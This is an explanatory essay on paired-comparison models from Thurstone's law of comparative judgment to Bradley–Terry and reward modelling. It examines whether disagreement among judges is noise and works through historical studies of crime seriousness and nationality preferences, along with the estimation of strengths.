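# Paired-comparison models from Thurstone to reward modelling, and whether disagreement is noise

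## What does a paired-comparison model assume?

A paired-comparison model is a statistical model that turns choices between two things into a score for each thing. The data are counts of how often people chose each item over the other in every pair they compared. An analyst uses these counts to work out the scores, so that items with higher scores tend to win. Researchers have scored chess players, scientific journals, soft drinks and faces this way, and Cattelan's (2012) review of the statistics, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, adds carbon typewriter ribbons and moral values. AI developers now use the same models to turn people's opinions of a chatbot's answers into a training signal.

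*How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) describes two problems with asking people for scores: one person's 3 out of 10 may not be another person's 3, and a judge may meet something that deserves a 15. "Is A better than B?" is easier to answer and avoids both problems, but the answer doesn't show how much better one is than the other. The model has to infer that from how often the answers conflict.

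### The parts of the model

Each item i has a latent utility, u_i. "Utility" is the economists' word for how much somebody values a thing, though in these models it can equally stand for the sharpness of an image or the strength of a chess player. "Latent" means that nobody observes it. When a judge compares items i and j, the model adds a random term to each utility, and the item with the higher total wins. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, set this out compactly. Writing X_i and X_j for the random terms,

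P(i chosen over j) = P(u_i + X_i > u_j + X_j) = F(u_i − u_j).

The second step rearranges the inequality, since item i wins whenever X_j − X_i is less than u_i − u_j. F(t) is therefore the probability that X_j − X_i is less than t. If both random terms follow the same distribution, F(0) is one half, so two items of equal utility are each chosen half the time. As u_i − u_j grows, F(u_i − u_j) approaches 1. A random utility model is any model in which utilities are random variables and the chosen item is the one with the highest utility.

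What remains is the shape of F, and two shapes dominate. If the random terms follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), F(t) is Φ(t), the area under a standard bell curve to the left of t. Statisticians call this the Thurstone model. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function instead:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic form arises when the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. In practice, the choice between the two forms matters little. When Tsukida and Gupta plot the two curves with matched variances, the curves nearly coincide, though the logistic one gives slightly larger gaps for very lopsided results. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, treat the choice as a matter of taste.

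Other assumptions matter more than the shape of the curve. The model places all items on a single line, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If 70% of choices favour A over B and 70% favour B over C, the logistic model predicts that 84% will favour A over C. Real data can contradict this. Preferences may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, or a football team may do better at home than away. Makur and Singh built a statistical test to detect when data depart from the model in these ways. The basic version also treats every comparison as independent, even when the same person makes twenty of them.

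Cattelan's notation includes a subscript s for the subject who makes the choice, and drops it when a model ignores differences between judges. A model without that subscript is a single-utility model, which assumes that every judge has the same latent utilities and attributes all variation in choices to the random term.

### What the scores measure

Suppose 70% of choices favour A over B. To recover the utilities, the analyst runs the formula backwards. For the logistic model the inverse of F is the logarithm of the odds, so

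u_A − u_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

Choices reveal only the differences between items' utilities. Adding 5 to every utility changes no difference and therefore no choice, so analysts fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting one item's utility to zero. Cattelan points out that two people can make exactly the same choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. An item with a high score beat the others but may still be terrible.

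The unit is as arbitrary as the zero. Multiplying every utility and every random term by ten leaves every comparison unchanged. Tsukida and Gupta compare the result to a temperature scale, where someone had to choose both the zero and the size of a degree. In a paired-comparison model, the size of the random term sets the unit. The same 70% gives a gap of 0.52 in the normal model if the difference between the two random terms has a variance of 1, and 0.74 if each term separately has a variance of 1. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk prefer a scale on which a gap of 1 means that 75% of observers choose one item over the other, which makes the gap about 0.78.

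So a gap of 0.85 is a ratio, the difference in value divided by the amount of noise. People can produce the same gap by judging a small difference consistently or a large one carelessly. If the values of A and B stayed the same but the random terms doubled in size, the logistic gap would fall to 0.42 and A's share to about 60%.

At the other extreme, if everyone picks A, the formula takes the logarithm of 1/0 and the gap is infinite. Tsukida and Gupta discuss several repairs, such as adding half a vote to the empty cell. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise experimenters to compare items close enough in quality that observers sometimes confuse them, since a unanimous result gives no reliable distance. The method needs some conflict between answers because it uses that conflict to measure distance, so the source of the conflict affects what the distances mean.

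In one of Cattelan's examples, 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities in pairs, saying which of each pair they would rather visit. With Stockholm fixed at zero, the normal model puts London at 0.98 and Paris at 0.56. The gap of 0.42 implies that about 66% of choices between the two should go to London. We cannot tell from the gap whether the choices for Paris came from students who firmly preferred it or from students who could have chosen either.

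### Three groups with the same 70%

Here are three groups of 100 people, each comparing A with B.

- In the wavering group, everyone picks A seven times in ten and B the other three.
- In the split group, 70 people always pick A and 30 always pick B.
- In the guessing group, 40 people always pick A. The other 60 have no preference, but they have to answer, so they guess, and about 30 of them land on A.

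When each person answers once, all three groups produce about 70 choices for A, and the logistic model estimates a gap of 0.85 for each group. That estimate describes individual people only in the wavering group. If the model is fitted separately to each person's repeated answers, the gap in the split group is infinite, in A's favour for 70 people and in B's favour for 30. In the guessing group, it is infinite for 40 people and zero for 60.

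A better analysis of the same answers will not help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that when anonymous judges each answer once and must pick a side, the data determine the overall balance between A and B, but not how much of the conflict is lasting or how many people had no preference. One of their examples uses the same 70%. A million more respondents would make the 70% more precise but would not make the three groups any easier to tell apart.

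The groups differ in how their answers change when the same people are asked again. All the conflict in the wavering group is within-person inconsistency, which means that one judge gives different answers to the same comparison on different occasions. The split group has only persistent disagreement, or differences between judges that remain when each is asked again. The guessing group has some of both. Its guessers change their answers, but the people who want A also differ persistently from the people who don't care, even though nobody in the group prefers B. A short calculation can measure the persistent part if the same people answer repeatedly.

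Saravanan and colleagues note that a persistent difference between judges may reflect their values, but may also arise because two people interpret the instructions differently and stick to their interpretations.

What hides the guessers is forced choice, a task in which the judge must pick one of two items and cannot answer "equal" or "neither". It is a common design, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend it because a third answer makes the modelling harder. The Vienna students did have a third answer. Between Milan and Barcelona, 104 chose Milan, 132 chose Barcelona and 67 had no preference. Cattelan's first analysis gives half of the undecided to each city, which is what coin-flipping would have done on average, and after that step more than a fifth of the students have disappeared from view. (Cattelan then fits a better model that keeps them.)

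Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference choose at random, a deliberate choice that gives forced choice its best chance of preserving information. If those people instead tend to pick whichever item appears first, the 70% figure is inaccurate.

### The noise reading

According to the noise reading, judges who disagree are departing at random from one shared value. This is at least a natural way to describe the wavering group, since everyone in it behaves alike. For the split group, it means that the 30 people who would pick B every time have in some sense made a mistake.

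The formula doesn't imply that disagreement is noise. F(u_A − u_B) = 0.7 can also describe a group in which 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, if the randomness lies in which person is asked. Calling the disagreement noise adds a claim about where the variation comes from, and the choices alone don't provide evidence for that claim.

Analysts often don't need to separate differences between observers from one observer's changes of mind. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk put both into a single normal noise term. That seems reasonable to me for image-quality work such as ranking compression methods, where the aim is one average score. Even there, it can be unclear how to treat an observer who disagrees. In a study of video processing with 18 observers, their software flagged one person as a possible outlier, with a score of 2.72 against a customary threshold of 1.5. That observer had a different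 opinion of three of the methods but answered much like everyone else on the rest. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk kept the answers because they could not justify removing them.

The distinction matters whenever somebody must act on the score. If A is chosen for everyone, nobody in the guessing group loses anything, but 30 people in the split group get an item they would always have turned down. It might be better to give different people in the split group different items, if that is possible. Saravanan and colleagues list the options as averaging the noise away, personalising, or going back to ask more questions, and the 70% figure alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

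This problem also arises at scale in AI training. Annotators, the people who label data, choose the better of two AI responses to the same prompt. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the AI to produce responses that score higher. Annotators can't always mark two responses as equally good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes some scales with a "tie" in the middle and an early eight-step scale from the AI company Anthropic without one. The eight steps recorded how strong each preference was, but the reward model was trained only on which response the annotator preferred.

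The standard reward model is a single-utility model with the logistic F. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the formula implicitly assumes all annotators share one latent preference mechanism, while real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Inattention seems like a reason to discount someone's answer, but a difference in values is not obviously one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual practice treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. They grant that this has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree.

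Liu and colleagues think that when people disagree, the hard part is deciding, before fitting a model, whether to estimate an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or something else. That decision depends on what the disagreement consists of. If people differ in what they value, can their choices reveal it? How much of the disagreement researchers have measured is error? And what would justify telling the 30 people who always pick B that they are mistaken?

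## How did Thurstone get from one person's wavering to a group's values?

Thurstone's model grew out of psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities such as weight and brightness relate to what people perceive. In a typical experiment, an observer lifted two cylinders and said which felt heavier, several hundred times over. The experimenter knew the weights and wanted to find out how finely the observer could tell them apart. Careful experimenters used cylinders that looked identical and, according to *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, kept them at the same temperature, because the observer handled the standard cylinder more often than the others and could have recognised it by its warmth.

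The field had two famous laws, both from nineteenth-century Germany. Under Weber's law, the smallest increase a person can notice is a constant fraction of the starting amount. Somebody who needs 2 extra grams to notice a change in a 100-gram weight will need 4 with a 200-gram weight. Gustav Fechner then proposed a scale for sensation. *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) traces his reasoning to the principle that how different two stimuli feel depends only on their ratio. This leads to a logarithm, S = k log R, where R is the physical magnitude and S the sensation. Going from 100 to 200 grams therefore feels like the same size of step as going from 200 to 400.

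Louis Thurstone, who taught these methods at the University of Chicago, objected in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927) that nobody had ever found a "just noticeable difference". As the difference between two weights grows, the share of correct answers climbs smoothly from 50% towards 100%, with no point at which an observer suddenly starts to notice it. Experimenters pick a percentage, usually 75%, and call the difference that produces it just noticeable. It interested Thurstone that an observer could compare the same two weights twice and give different answers. Since the weights were the same both times, something in the observer must have changed.

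Thurstone also found experiments with lifted weights dull. Decades later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled livening up his classes by asking students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. This gave him tables of proportions but no theory to explain them. He wanted a theory that would let him work out a few erased entries in a table from the rest. Finding it took many months, "longer than I should admit".

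### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone began with one observer and one specimen, such as a weight, a shade of grey or a page of handwriting. The specimen produces an impression each time the observer attends to it, and the impression varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone called this impression a "discriminal process", and in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) he let readers think of it as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The most common impression gives the specimen its scale value, S, which the previous section called a latent utility. The standard deviation of the impressions is the specimen's discriminal dispersion, σ.

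Now the observer compares two specimens. On a given occasion, specimen 1 produces an impression a and specimen 2 produces an impression b, and the observer chooses specimen 1 if a − b is positive. Over many occasions, a varies around S1 with standard deviation σ1, and b varies around S2 with standard deviation σ2. The difference a − b therefore varies around S1 − S2, and its variance is

σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2,

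where r is the correlation between the two impressions' departures from their usual values. If the impressions follow bell curves, so does their difference. The chance that the difference is positive then depends only on how many standard deviations its average lies above zero. Thurstone called this number x12. The experimenter works backwards to it from specimen 1's win rate, using a table of the normal distribution. A win rate of 50% gives an x12 of 0, 75% gives 0.674, and 84% gives about 1. Multiplying x12 by the standard deviation of the difference recovers the distance between the two scale values:

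S1 − S2 = x12·√(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2).

This is the law of comparative judgment. In *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), Thurstone used it to show that differences an observer notices equally often need not seem equally large, contrary to what psychologists of the time generally assumed. Suppose an observer picks the better of two ordinary handwriting specimens 75% of the time, and does the same with two eccentric ones. If the dispersion of each ordinary specimen is 1 and that of each eccentric one is 2, and r is zero, the gap is 0.95 in the ordinary pair and 1.91 in the eccentric pair. The eccentric specimens differ twice as much in how good they seem, but the observer is right no more often because impressions of them also vary twice as much.

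Thurstone thought practice worked by shrinking the dispersions. Two lights look about as bright to a trained observer as to a novice, but the trained observer confuses them less often.

The correlation r covers anything that affects both impressions at once. An observer in a generous mood may think better of both handwriting specimens, which makes r positive. If one fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, r is negative. A shared mood cancels out of the comparison, so the difference between the two impressions varies less, and a smaller gap produces the same win rate. With both dispersions at 1, a 75% win rate means a gap of 0.67 if r is 0.5, and 1.17 if r is −0.5.

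There is no independent measure of how excellent handwriting seems, so Thurstone could space the scale so that a single observer's impressions of one specimen formed a bell curve. For that reason, he didn't count the curve as an assumption in the single-observer case. But the same spacing might not work for the other specimens. To test whether it does, an experimenter can calculate the distance between specimens A and B by comparing both with C, then again by comparing both with D, and check that the two results agree. Thurstone reported that the distributions were reasonably close to normal in most of his experiments, but that the curve didn't apply for certain stimuli.

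An experimenter can identify wrong answers about weights by putting the cylinders on a balance, but there is no equivalent check for handwriting. Thurstone's working rule in *Psychophysical Analysis* was to treat the observer's more frequent answer as the correct one. This is hardly controversial for one observer, since it only compares a person's answers with that same person's other answers.

### What changes when a group does the judging

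The full formula has too many unknowns for everyday use, so Thurstone set out five cases. Each keeps the assumptions of the earlier ones, except that Case II replaces the single observer with a group.

| Case | What it adds | S1 − S2 |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer judges every pair many times, and r is the same for every pair | x12·√(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) |
| II | Many observers each judge every pair once | x12·√(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) |
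| III | r is zero | x12·√(σ1² + σ2²) |
| IV | The dispersions differ only slightly | 0.707·x12·(σ1 + σ2) |
| V | All dispersions are equal, and their common value is the unit | 1.414·x12 |

Case I assumes the same correlation, r, for every pair so that the problem can be solved. If each pair had its own correlation, every new comparison would add an unknown as well as an equation, and there would always be more unknowns than equations. With one r for all pairs, five specimens give ten equations and nine unknowns: four scale values, four dispersions and r. The fifth specimen's scale value is set as the zero and its dispersion as the unit. Case IV makes the equation linear, which was a serious advantage when people did the arithmetic by hand. Case V is the simplest, and statisticians now usually mean this case by "the Thurstone model", although Thurstone recommended it only for rather coarse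 scaling and said that nobody should assume equal dispersions without an experimental test.

Case II uses the same formula as Case I, but its data describe a group instead of one person, while Cases III to V simplify the mathematics. Thurstone introduced Case II because nobody will judge a long list of pairs several hundred times, but several hundred people can each judge it once. He treated 200 answers from 200 people as if they were 200 answers from one person.

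Thurstone saw that this needed a justification. For a single observer, he could stretch the scale until the impressions formed a bell curve. Once he had fixed the scale, he couldn't stretch it again to suit a group, so whether 200 people's impressions of one specimen form a bell curve on it is a question of fact. He thought they probably did for lifted weights. He was less certain about handwriting and English compositions, but judged the assumption safe if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimen.

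Such a split would matter because in Case II the dispersion, σ, has to include the differences between people. In Case I, it measures only how much one person's impression of a specimen varies. If one person's impressions have variance w² and people's average impressions have variance b², then w² + b² replaces w² in Case II. With one answer per person, the analyst sees only the sum.

In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone's examples of specimens that might have an unusually large dispersion included handwriting in German script, which could provoke judgments that had little to do with the handwriting. Suppose half the judges admire German script, half dislike it, and all of them would give the same verdict tomorrow. Each judge's own dispersion for the specimen would be small in Case I, but the group's dispersion would be large in Case II. Thurstone called a specimen with a large dispersion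 "ambiguous", even though no judge in this group finds the specimen ambiguous.

### Nineteen crimes

Thurstone applied the method to moral opinion in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). He gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, including vagrancy, libel, arson and homicide, and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each pair. The choice was forced, so students who thought two offences equally serious still had to underline one, "even if you have to make a sort of guess". Some students in a trial run hadn't known what all the offences were, so Thurstone supplied a sheet of definitions. No more than five students skipped any one pair.

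Thurstone said at the outset that he meant the seriousness of offences as people judged it, and that the group might be quite wrong by some objective standard. But he used laboratory terms, calling the spread of judgments about an offence its "standard error of observation", and he took the most common perceived difference between two offences to be the true one.

Vagrancy ranked as the least serious offence, and Thurstone set its value to zero. Rape ranked as the most serious, and all four sex offences on the list scored higher than every property offence. In the direct comparison, 56% of the students judged homicide worse than rape, but rape scored higher against the other offences and so finished above homicide. Thurstone thought this inconsistency might only reflect unreliability in the data.

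To calculate the scale values, he first treated all the errors as equal and summed across the table. He then went back and estimated a separate error for each offence. These numbers allowed him to predict what the students should have said about any pair. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and an error of 0.438, while forgery had a value of 1.562 and an error of 0.613. With r at zero, the formula gives

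x = (2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.711 / 0.753 = 0.94.

About 83% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.94 standard deviations above its mean, so 83% of the students should have called seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did.

Many of the other predictions came even closer. Some missed by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9, which Thurstone considered as good as one could expect from 266 people. That is a little generous, because when opinion divides about evenly among 266 people, the standard error of a percentage is about 3 points, so a miss of 9 is nearly three standard errors. Still, the result was impressive, because 36 adjustable numbers (19 values and 19 errors, less one of each to fix the zero and the unit) reproduced 171 proportions fairly well.

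The change from Case I to Case II hid the difference between one person's uncertainty and disagreement among people. Forgery's larger error could mean that each student was less sure what to think of forgery, or that the students held firmer and more varied opinions about it.

Thurstone explained the theory by describing one person who goes through the list repeatedly and sometimes judges an offence more leniently than usual. He then admitted that his data came from 266 people who had each gone through it once, which he called "a weak point in the argument." He had to assume that each offence had an average seriousness for the whole group, and that extreme judgments were less common than judgments near this average.

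He offered two reasons for thinking this reasonable. First, if students' judgments of an offence had been spread evenly along the scale, the columns of his table would have formed straight lines when he plotted them against each other, and they didn't. This is evidence against a flat distribution, but only weak evidence against one with two peaks, which a divided group would produce. The second reason, which he found more convincing, was that the predicted proportions matched the observed ones well. But matching proportions can only confirm a theory about proportions, and the three groups in the previous section all produced the same 70%.

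### Twenty-one nationalities

Thurstone designed *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) as a severe test of the law. He asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with. The list of 21 made 210 pairs, and the students again had to choose one from each pair.

Thurstone deliberately left the group as mixed as he found it. About 15% of the students were Jewish, 64% Protestant and 10% Catholic, and at least 40% of their parents and grandparents had been born abroad. He expected prejudice, religion and unfamiliarity to affect the answers, and he thought it very questionable whether the group's feelings about any nationality would follow a bell curve. He said that interpreting such a scale, rather than just testing the method, would require a fairly homogeneous group. He still used Case V, which assumes a bell curve with the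 same dispersion for every nationality.

The model fit the data surprisingly well. With the value for American set to zero, it had only 20 adjustable numbers to reproduce 210 proportions, and its average error was three percentage points. Thurstone took this as showing "rather convincingly" that the law could measure the preferences of a mixed group as well as sensations of weight.

The item "Jew" had the largest average misfit, 0.06, which was twice the overall average. Thurstone's explanation was that Jewish students made up 15% of the group and that prejudice against Jews was common among the others. He wrote that the distribution of attitudes probably departed a good deal from the bell curve and "might even be bimodal", or two-peaked. Even a single-peaked distribution, he added, would probably be wider for this item than for the others, which would also break the assumptions of Case V.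 His own data therefore seemed to show a divided group, though an error of six percentage points is not large, and a less attentive analyst could have overlooked it.

Thurstone also included 21 repeated pairs, scattered through the form so that students would be unlikely to remember their first answers. He used the repeats to estimate the error in the proportions of students choosing each nationality. The first and second proportions differed by 0.019 on average, which was not much less than the model's misfit of 0.03. He did not use the repeats for the check that Case II needs, although they seem suited to it because the same people answered the same question twice.

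A group's proportions can stay nearly the same even if many of its members change their answers. Suppose that 60 out of 100 students choose Swedes over Italians the first time and 58 do so the second time. Two students may have switched to Italians, or 30 of the original 60 may have switched to Italians while 28 of the other 40 switched to Swedes. In the first case nearly all the disagreement between students persists, while in the second more than half the students contradict their own earlier answers.

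If we assume that students changed their answers independently of each other, we can use the figure of 0.019 to make a rough estimate of how many switched. The variance of the difference between the two proportions is then the share of students who switched, divided by 239. An average difference of 0.019 would fit with roughly one student in seven switching on a typical repeated pair. This estimate is based on only 21 pairs, and it doesn't identify which students switched or whether they were the ones in the minority. Thurstone could have counted the switches, because he had 239 completed forms with both answers on each, but he reported only the proportions.

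He also proposed using the method to measure tolerance, and here mixing up the two kinds of variation leads to a real mistake. The Chicago students' scale spanned nearly six units from the most to the least preferred nationality. Thurstone suggested that a group whose scale spanned only three would be more tolerant and "international" in outlook, because its proportions would stay closer to one half. But proportions also stay close to one half when strong prejudices cancel out. If half of a group strongly dislikes Italians and likes Swedes, and the other half feels the reverse, the two nationalities get the same score, and the group would count as perfectly tolerant on that pair by Thurstone's index.

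### Measuring the differences instead

In the same years, Thurstone was also developing a method for measuring differences between people. *The Measurement of Value* describes the nationality study as a transition from psychophysics to attitude measurement, and the attitude scales of 1928 and 1929 went much further. *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928) set out to show how opinion in a group is distributed along a line, for instance from extreme pacifism to extreme militarism. Thurstone wrote that there was "no reason whatever" to assume that opinion in any group about anything is normally distributed.

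That is hard to reconcile with a method that fits a bell curve to students' feelings about each of 21 nationalities. The attitude scale avoids this difficulty by using two tasks, each with a different question.

The researcher first builds the scale by collecting 80 to 100 statements about war and peace, writing each on a card, and asking two or three hundred people to sort the cards into eleven piles, from the most pacifistic to the most militaristic. The sorters judge where each statement belongs, not whether they agree with it. The scale value of a statement is the point below which half of the sorters place it, and its ambiguity is the spread of their placements. A statement that most sorters put in pile 8 or 9 has a clear meaning, but if they scatter it between pile 3 and pile 9, the researcher drops it as too ambiguous.

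Other people then read the finished list and mark every statement they agree with. Each person's position is the average scale value of the statements they marked. Plotting these positions shows how opinion is distributed in the group, and two peaks mean that the group is divided.

Here the sorters' disagreement could plausibly be error. A pacifist and a militarist can disagree completely about war and still agree, without giving up any of their values, that "we should abolish the army" is a more pacifistic statement than "we should keep a small army". In the crime study, Thurstone had asked for the students' moral views, yet he counted the differences between those views as part of the "error of observation". The attitude work treated even a single respondent's day-to-day changes more carefully. Thurstone pointed out that a person's attitude might really have changed, and that researchers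 would need to know the scale's own error before they could say so.

In *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929), Thurstone conceded that the method might not be theoretically correct and that something better might replace it. The method assumes that the sorters' opinions don't affect where they put the cards. Thurstone proposed a test of this that he regarded as crucial, in which militarists would build one scale and pacifists another from the same statements, to see whether the values matched.

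A few years later, Hinckley ran a test of this kind in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale*, using 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans. The sorters were 850 students from nine schools, 600 of them white and 250 Black. Hinckley kept two groups of white sorters, one hostile to Black people and one sympathetic, and compared the scale values each group produced. The values correlated at 0.98 between these two groups and at 0.935 between the hostile white sorters and the Black sorters. These results look like a clear success for Thurstone's assumption.

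But Hinckley had first excluded every sorter who put 30 or more statements in a single pile, on the grounds that such bunching showed carelessness and a poor ability to tell the statements apart. The bunching was especially noticeable among the Black students. Hinckley argued that the statements were spread fairly evenly over the scale, so a careful sorter would have spread them out too. This comes close to assuming what the experiment was meant to test. If someone's own position made thirty of the statements look equally insulting, that person would put them in one pile, and Hinckley would discard the result as careless. The later paper *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure* reports that the psychologists Hovland and Sherif did find that judges with widely different views on the same issue placed certain statements differently, especially the supposedly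 neutral ones. So people may not fully agree even on what a statement means.

Thurstone eventually gave up the group bell curve as a general assumption. In his retrospect in *The Measurement of Value*, he called it defensible for many kinds of stimuli and "almost certainly not valid" for others. He argued that one can hardly assume that liking for artichokes, oysters or corn bread follows a bell curve, since the distribution depends on who is in the group. He described a new method that assumes a normal distribution only for the errors a single person makes when repeating a judgment. Once the scale is built this way, it becomes "a question of fact" whether the group's liking for oysters has one peak, a long tail or two peaks. Thurstone planned to keep using the law of comparative judgment but to apply it to records of each individual's consistency, returning after some thirty years to the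 repeated judgments of one observer.

### The crime scale, forty and sixty years on

Other researchers kept returning to the crime study, partly because Thurstone had documented it so well. Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, repeated it with American students. Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, summarises the results: the overall ranking was much the same as in 1927, but the students judged property crimes and crimes against the person more serious relative to sex crimes than before. Rape was the exception among the sex crimes, though it too had slipped from first place to second.

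Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, used Thurstone's original pairs and definitions with 260 college students and found a correlation of 0.51 with the 1927 scale values. Stone called the similarity remarkable, but it seems modest for two groups of students judging the same 19 offences, since the correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Some changes are easy to understand. Bootlegging was more serious to students living under Prohibition, and seduction no longer shocked people as much. Thurstone himself said that his nationality rankings described one group of undergraduates and would vary from one group to another. So if the judges were all making errors around a shared value, that value was specific to their group and time.

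These comparisons are between groups and don't measure disagreement within them. Trynes, for instance, found that New Zealand students and soldiers produced broadly similar scales, as did men and women. But two groups can have similar averages even if the members of each disagree among themselves in similar ways.

In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, Borg (1988) had eighty students compare ten crimes in every possible pair. They made the usual forced choices and also gave ratios for how much more serious one crime was than the other. According to Trynes, Borg objected to forced choice because people often protest when they have to pick one of two crimes that they consider equally serious. Trynes replied that a method's validity depends on theory and data, whatever respondents think of it. That is a fair answer to the protests, but forced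 choice still hides the students who were undecided.

The averaged data fitted Thurstone's model very well, and the resulting scale resembled those of Thurstone and Coombs. Borg then analysed the students one by one and found that 69% of the averaged data combined the answers of distinct subgroups. Members of these subgroups divided the crimes into sets, and crimes from different sets were not comparable in seriousness. These students therefore had no single scale from the least to the most serious crime, although the group's data produced one. Borg concluded that the seriousness scale was a "population lawfulness", a regularity that holds for the group as a whole.

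## What did Bradley, Terry and Luce add?

Thurstone's law needed tables of the normal curve and, in its full form, a good deal of algebra. A simpler formula appeared within two years, in a paper about chess tournaments by a German mathematician better known for his work on set theory. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, wanted to rank players fairly when some of them had played more games than others or had met weaker opponents. He gave each player a positive number π, the player's strength, and supposed that

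P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. The ratio of two strengths is the odds that one player beats the other, so multiplying every strength by ten doesn't change the odds. The formula π_i / (π_i + π_j) is the logistic formula from the first section in different notation. If u is the natural logarithm of π, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by π_i gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j))).

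In *Introductory note to 1928*, Glickman remarks that Zermelo simply asserted the formula. Zermelo tried it on the New York tournament of 1924, which the former world champion Emanuel Lasker had won. Lasker, also a mathematician, wrote to him in appreciation, but hardly anyone else noticed the work. According to Glickman, the statisticians who took up the subject in the 1950s did not cite the paper and may never have heard of it. Arpad Elo, whose chess ratings are based on the same model, did not cite it either.

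Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula again in 1952, and it now carries their names. They were interested in food, and Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, told food technologists that paired comparisons suited tasters, who tire quickly. He raised the usual worry that people use a scoring scale differently, and also quoted two researchers who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick" because the gap between two samples' scores shrank when a better third sample was added.

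For a small panel whose job is to detect differences between products, Bradley required each judge to show that they could repeat a judgment, but he said that in some cases the judges need not agree on what they prefer. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith had already proposed a coefficient of agreement between judges and a separate coefficient of consistency for a single judge, based on how often that judge's preferences went round in a circle, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

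Bradley and Terry reached their formula by extending the obvious model for two items to any number of them. Slightly later, in 1953, Bradley showed that replacing Thurstone's bell curve with a very similar curve gives exactly the same model, and thanked the statistician R. A. Fisher for the suggestion. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects some twenty other ways to derive it. One is to require that the odds of A over B, multiplied by the odds of B over C, equal the odds of A over C. Another is to look for the simplest formula that behaves sensibly, which takes at least two arithmetic operations. None of these derivations requires an assumption about whether the variation comes from one judge or from many.

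### Estimating the strengths

Researchers usually estimate the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

First, write down the probability of each result. If i won against j, it is π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Second, multiply these probabilities together, on the assumption that the results are independent. Every win by item i puts one π_i into the numerator, and every comparison of i with j puts one (π_i + π_j) into the denominator. If a_i is the number of wins for item i and n_ij is the number of times judges compared i with j, the likelihood is

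L = (product over items of π_i^a_i) / (product over pairs of (π_i + π_j)^n_ij).

Third, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to π_i and set the result to zero. After a little rearrangement this gives

a_i = sum over j of n_ij · π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The right-hand side is item i's expected number of wins under the model, so the best strengths are those that make every item's expected wins equal its actual wins.

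Fourth, solve these equations. There is generally no direct solution, because each strength depends on all the others, so the analyst guesses and then improves the guess. Zermelo's method was to calculate

new π_i = a_i / (sum over j of n_ij / (π_i + π_j))

for each item, using the old strengths on the right, and to repeat until the numbers settle.

In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. Each version's strength starts at 0.25, and the four strengths always add up to 1.

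| Version | Comparisons | Wins | Share won | Strength after one round | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 26% | 0.137 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 261 | 205 | 79% | 0.409 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 | 39% | 0.204 | 0.143 |

For version 1, the first round divides 251 comparisons by 0.25 + 0.25 to get 502, then divides 66 wins by 502 to get 0.131. Rescaling the four results to add up to 1 turns this into 0.137. About ten rounds are typically enough for four decimal places.

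Version 1 won more comparisons than version 3 but has less than half its strength. Version 1 took part in more than twice as many comparisons, and 140 of them were against version 2, the strongest. Zermelo wanted to solve this problem for chess. The judges never compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but both faced versions 1 and 2, so the model can still predict that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time.

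The method fails if the items fall into two groups and nothing in one group ever beats anything in the other. The data then don't limit how much stronger the winning group could be, so the estimated gap grows without limit. Otherwise the procedure converges slowly to a single best answer from any starting point. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equations into an iteration that reaches the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also favours Newman's version.

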